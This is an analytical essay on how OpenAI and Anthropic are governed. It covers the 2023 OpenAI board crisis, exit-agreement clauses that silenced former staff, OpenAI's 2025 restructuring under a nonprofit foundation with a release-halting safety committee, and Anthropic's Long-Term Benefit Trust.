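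Vox Future Perfect argued that a company that wants both safety and sales must repeatedly choose between them, and that investors and competitors always push it towards sales. Even a board that won every internal argument would later struggle to attract researchers and investors. OpenAI's directors had reportedly told staff that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Researchers and investors would notice that and drift towards companies whose boards made no such threats.

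The Vox analysis concluded that if society wants to slow AI down, governments will have to do it. It cited the precedent of cybersecurity, where the US government relied on voluntary frameworks for decades while companies kept selling insecure products. It left open what the rules for AI should be and whether regulation was a good idea at all.

Vox Future Perfect's analysis attributed the directors' action to concern that AI was advancing too fast, citing reports of a research breakthrough called Q* and of an approach to Anthropic about a merger. Later testimony points instead to the directors' distrust of Altman. This does little to weaken the argument, which depends on the board's defeat rather than its motive. It may even strengthen the argument, because a board that could not remove an executive for misleading it would probably do no better in a dispute about technical risk, where the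 staff might honestly disagree with the directors.

One objection is that the directors lost because they handled the firing badly, and that one failure by four people is weak evidence about nonprofit control in general. With a written case and a successor willing to defend it, they might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

This is a good answer to the claim that no corporate structure can work, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's structure in 2023. Directors rarely dismiss a chief executive and will usually make mistakes when they do, so a safeguard that fails at the first mistake offers little protection. Skeet thought the board had made the right choice, but still took its defeat to mean that ethics had no chance against profit.

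In May 2024 Toner and McCauley, two of the defeated directors, called in The Economist for government regulation of AI companies. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied with their own article. According to Fortune (2024), they wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact, and that he had often called for regulation himself. Their account may well be accurate, but the old directors' complaint was that Altman told different people different things, which they discovered only by comparing notes.

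### Employees who could not talk

Directors with jobs elsewhere need employees to tell them what is going on. OpenAI's directors learned about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 only through a remark in a hallway. The public depends even more on insiders, mostly those who have left.

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, announced that they were leaving. The team's job was to keep future AI systems acting on their makers' goals. Samuel (2024) wrote in *I lost trust* that OpenAI had been losing safety-minded employees for months and was now "positively hemorrhaging them". A later Lawfare article connected the departures with the failed firing and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and had also "lost trust" in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

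In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power, but the team received about 1 or 2 percent, according to the New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised. Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its computing power, so it can break a promise like this for years without their noticing.

OpenAI set up a smaller "mission alignment" team in 2024 and later disbanded that too, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Disbanding it is weaker evidence of neglect, because its seven members moved to other teams and may have continued the same work there.

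Most of those who left OpenAI gave no reasons. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", though a few days later he said he was worried about the company's shift away from safety. Piper found that so few people talked because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were often worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said publicly that he had given up the money.

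OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised on 18 May. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it.

Four days later Vox published a second article, which Business Insider credits to Piper, based on leaked documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for employees' shares. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to take the shares back and let it decide who could sell shares in a tender offer. When one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that he would be shut out of future sales. That would have left him with no way to sell his shares, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing from him.

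Altman could have signed the papers without reading the clauses. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the clauses dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed them only about a month earlier. Piper found it hard to see how executives could have signed such papers without realising what was in them. Either Altman knew about the clauses and his apology was false, or the chief executive had missed a threat that his company was making to its own staff.

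The agreements bound people who had left, but another clause affected current employees by allowing OpenAI, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. A researcher who took a safety complaint to the directors could therefore lose years of past pay along with the job. Vox reported no case in which OpenAI had used the clause this way, but the clause could keep cautious employees quiet even if OpenAI never used it.

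Within five days of Piper's first article, OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release most former employees from them. Piper called this "a huge step forward" but wanted a further promise that nobody would lose access to share sales for refusing to sign.

The clauses in OpenAI's exit agreements stayed in place for about five years under a charter that promised to put humanity first, until leaks and a journalist's reporting led the company to remove them. Publicity may be less effective against an unsafe product, because a company can lose customers by delaying a model but gives up very little by rewriting an exit agreement.

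### How the charity kept control of OpenAI

After the crisis, investors pressed for a more conventional corporate structure. By late 2024, OpenAI had reportedly promised to complete its conversion to a for-profit company within two years or repay the more than $6 billion it had just raised. Piper expected the charity to give up control as part of the deal, and she focused on the price the charity would receive for it.

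Estimates of what the charity should receive ran from $37 billion to $80 billion. Shares that carry control of a company are often worth about 40 percent more than other shares. The charity also owned all returns above the investors' profit cap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that a fair deal would leave the charity with most of the shares.

Piper did not think the charity's loss of control had to be a disaster. A similar change at Mastercard had left behind a foundation worth $47 billion. She suggested that a very rich foundation might do more for humanity than a board whose authority had failed when it was needed, provided the charity was paid a fair price. If it was "shooed away with a quarter of the company", she wrote, people could call it a bait and switch.

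OpenAI then changed its plan, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Taylor said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California (statement reposted in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Effective Altruism Forum). Delaware's attorney general still wanted to check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control" (Axios, 2025, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*).

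The two officials had this influence because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Under US law, a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to protect them. Jill Horwitz, a law professor whom Piper quoted, had warned that with sums like $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak", but on the question of control it proved stronger than her warning suggested.

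OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the company's agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. It also allows a safety committee inside the foundation to halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety thresholds.

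The foundation did less well financially. Not For Private Gain's *November update* values the foundation's stake at $130 billion and compares this with 9 to 19 percent of the company under the December 2024 plan. But the foundation gave up the profits above the cap in exchange for a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, whose value OpenAI did not specify. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi compared the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money.

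The result is mixed by Piper's test. The foundation got almost exactly the quarter stake she had warned about, and it lost the asset that would matter most if OpenAI succeeded. But it was not pushed out, because it can still choose the whole board.

These negotiations also complicate the choice Lostri and colleagues offered between self-regulation and government. OpenAI's corporate structure survived partly because public officials had the authority to defend it. But their job was to protect a charity's purpose and property, and they had no comparable role in judging whether a particular model was dangerous.

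### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It chooses its directors in an unusual way. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 under a prospectus that divided power between a trust and the founders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include electing the other three directors. The founders can therefore outvote the outside shareholders but cannot choose a majority of the board.

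Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees and may have picked people who care about the mission, people who trust the founders, or both. An outsider would find it hard to tell which until the trustees and founders disagreed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
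|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven; founders control the vote on three |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | The board, where the trust's four directors have a majority |
| Who can stop a release? | Altman or a delegate; the foundation's safety committee can also halt it | Management; the prospectus does not clearly require it to ask the board |

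The answers about dismissal assume that each board has the usual power to hire and fire a chief executive.

### Would a "no" hold?

If the foundation's directors came to distrust Altman as their predecessors did, they could replace the company's board with people willing to fire him. But many of them also sit on that board, and the New Yorker, in Tech Brew's summary, describes the directors as Altman's allies. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

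The staff could threaten to leave again. OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, up from 770, so a single rival would struggle to hire them all, but the few hundred who matter most to its research could still find work quickly. Investors could also refuse again to invest more. Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI than in 2023 because the company has other large backers, such as SoftBank. That helps the directors only if those backers don't also side with Altman.

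Blocking the release of a single model should be easier than dismissing Altman, because he would keep his job, the staff would keep their shares, and few people resign over a delay. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can overrule that decision without removing anyone. This is an improvement on 2023, when the directors' best-known power, dismissing the CEO, was also their most destructive.

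The committee still needs to know when to step in, which the old directors found difficult with the GPT-4 approvals. OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both can ask questions, but they depend on people inside the company to answer truthfully. Power over releases may also come too late if a model is dangerous during training or while only employees are using it.

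At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could outvote the rest of the board and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The founders could not use their shares to remove those directors, but they could resign and ask their colleagues to follow, which is how Altman's side won. The listing adds to the pressure because Anthropic's employees could see the value of their shares fall within minutes of an announcement, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 feared for one planned share sale. The trustees may find it easier to hold out because they would lose no money of their own, but the employees they need to keep would lose a good deal.

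It is less clear who could stop a model at Anthropic. Frazier had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to bring such a decision to the board. A majority of directors could presumably order a halt, but only if someone told them about the danger in time. OpenAI's rules are better here because they give a specific committee the power to halt a release, and the company has agreed to them with a state official. Anthropic's founders may be more willing than Altman to delay a model, and if they did, their votes would protect them from impatient shareholders. If they became less cautious, the trust would be the main check on unsafe releases left inside the company.

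Both arrangements bind only the company that adopts them. If OpenAI's committee held back a model for six months, a competitor could release a similar one and take the customers. Knowing this, the committee's members might reasonably ask what a delay would achieve for humanity. A legal limit on every developer would make it easier for them to hold back a model. Better boards cannot solve this problem, and it is the strongest point in Lostri and colleagues' case for government rules.
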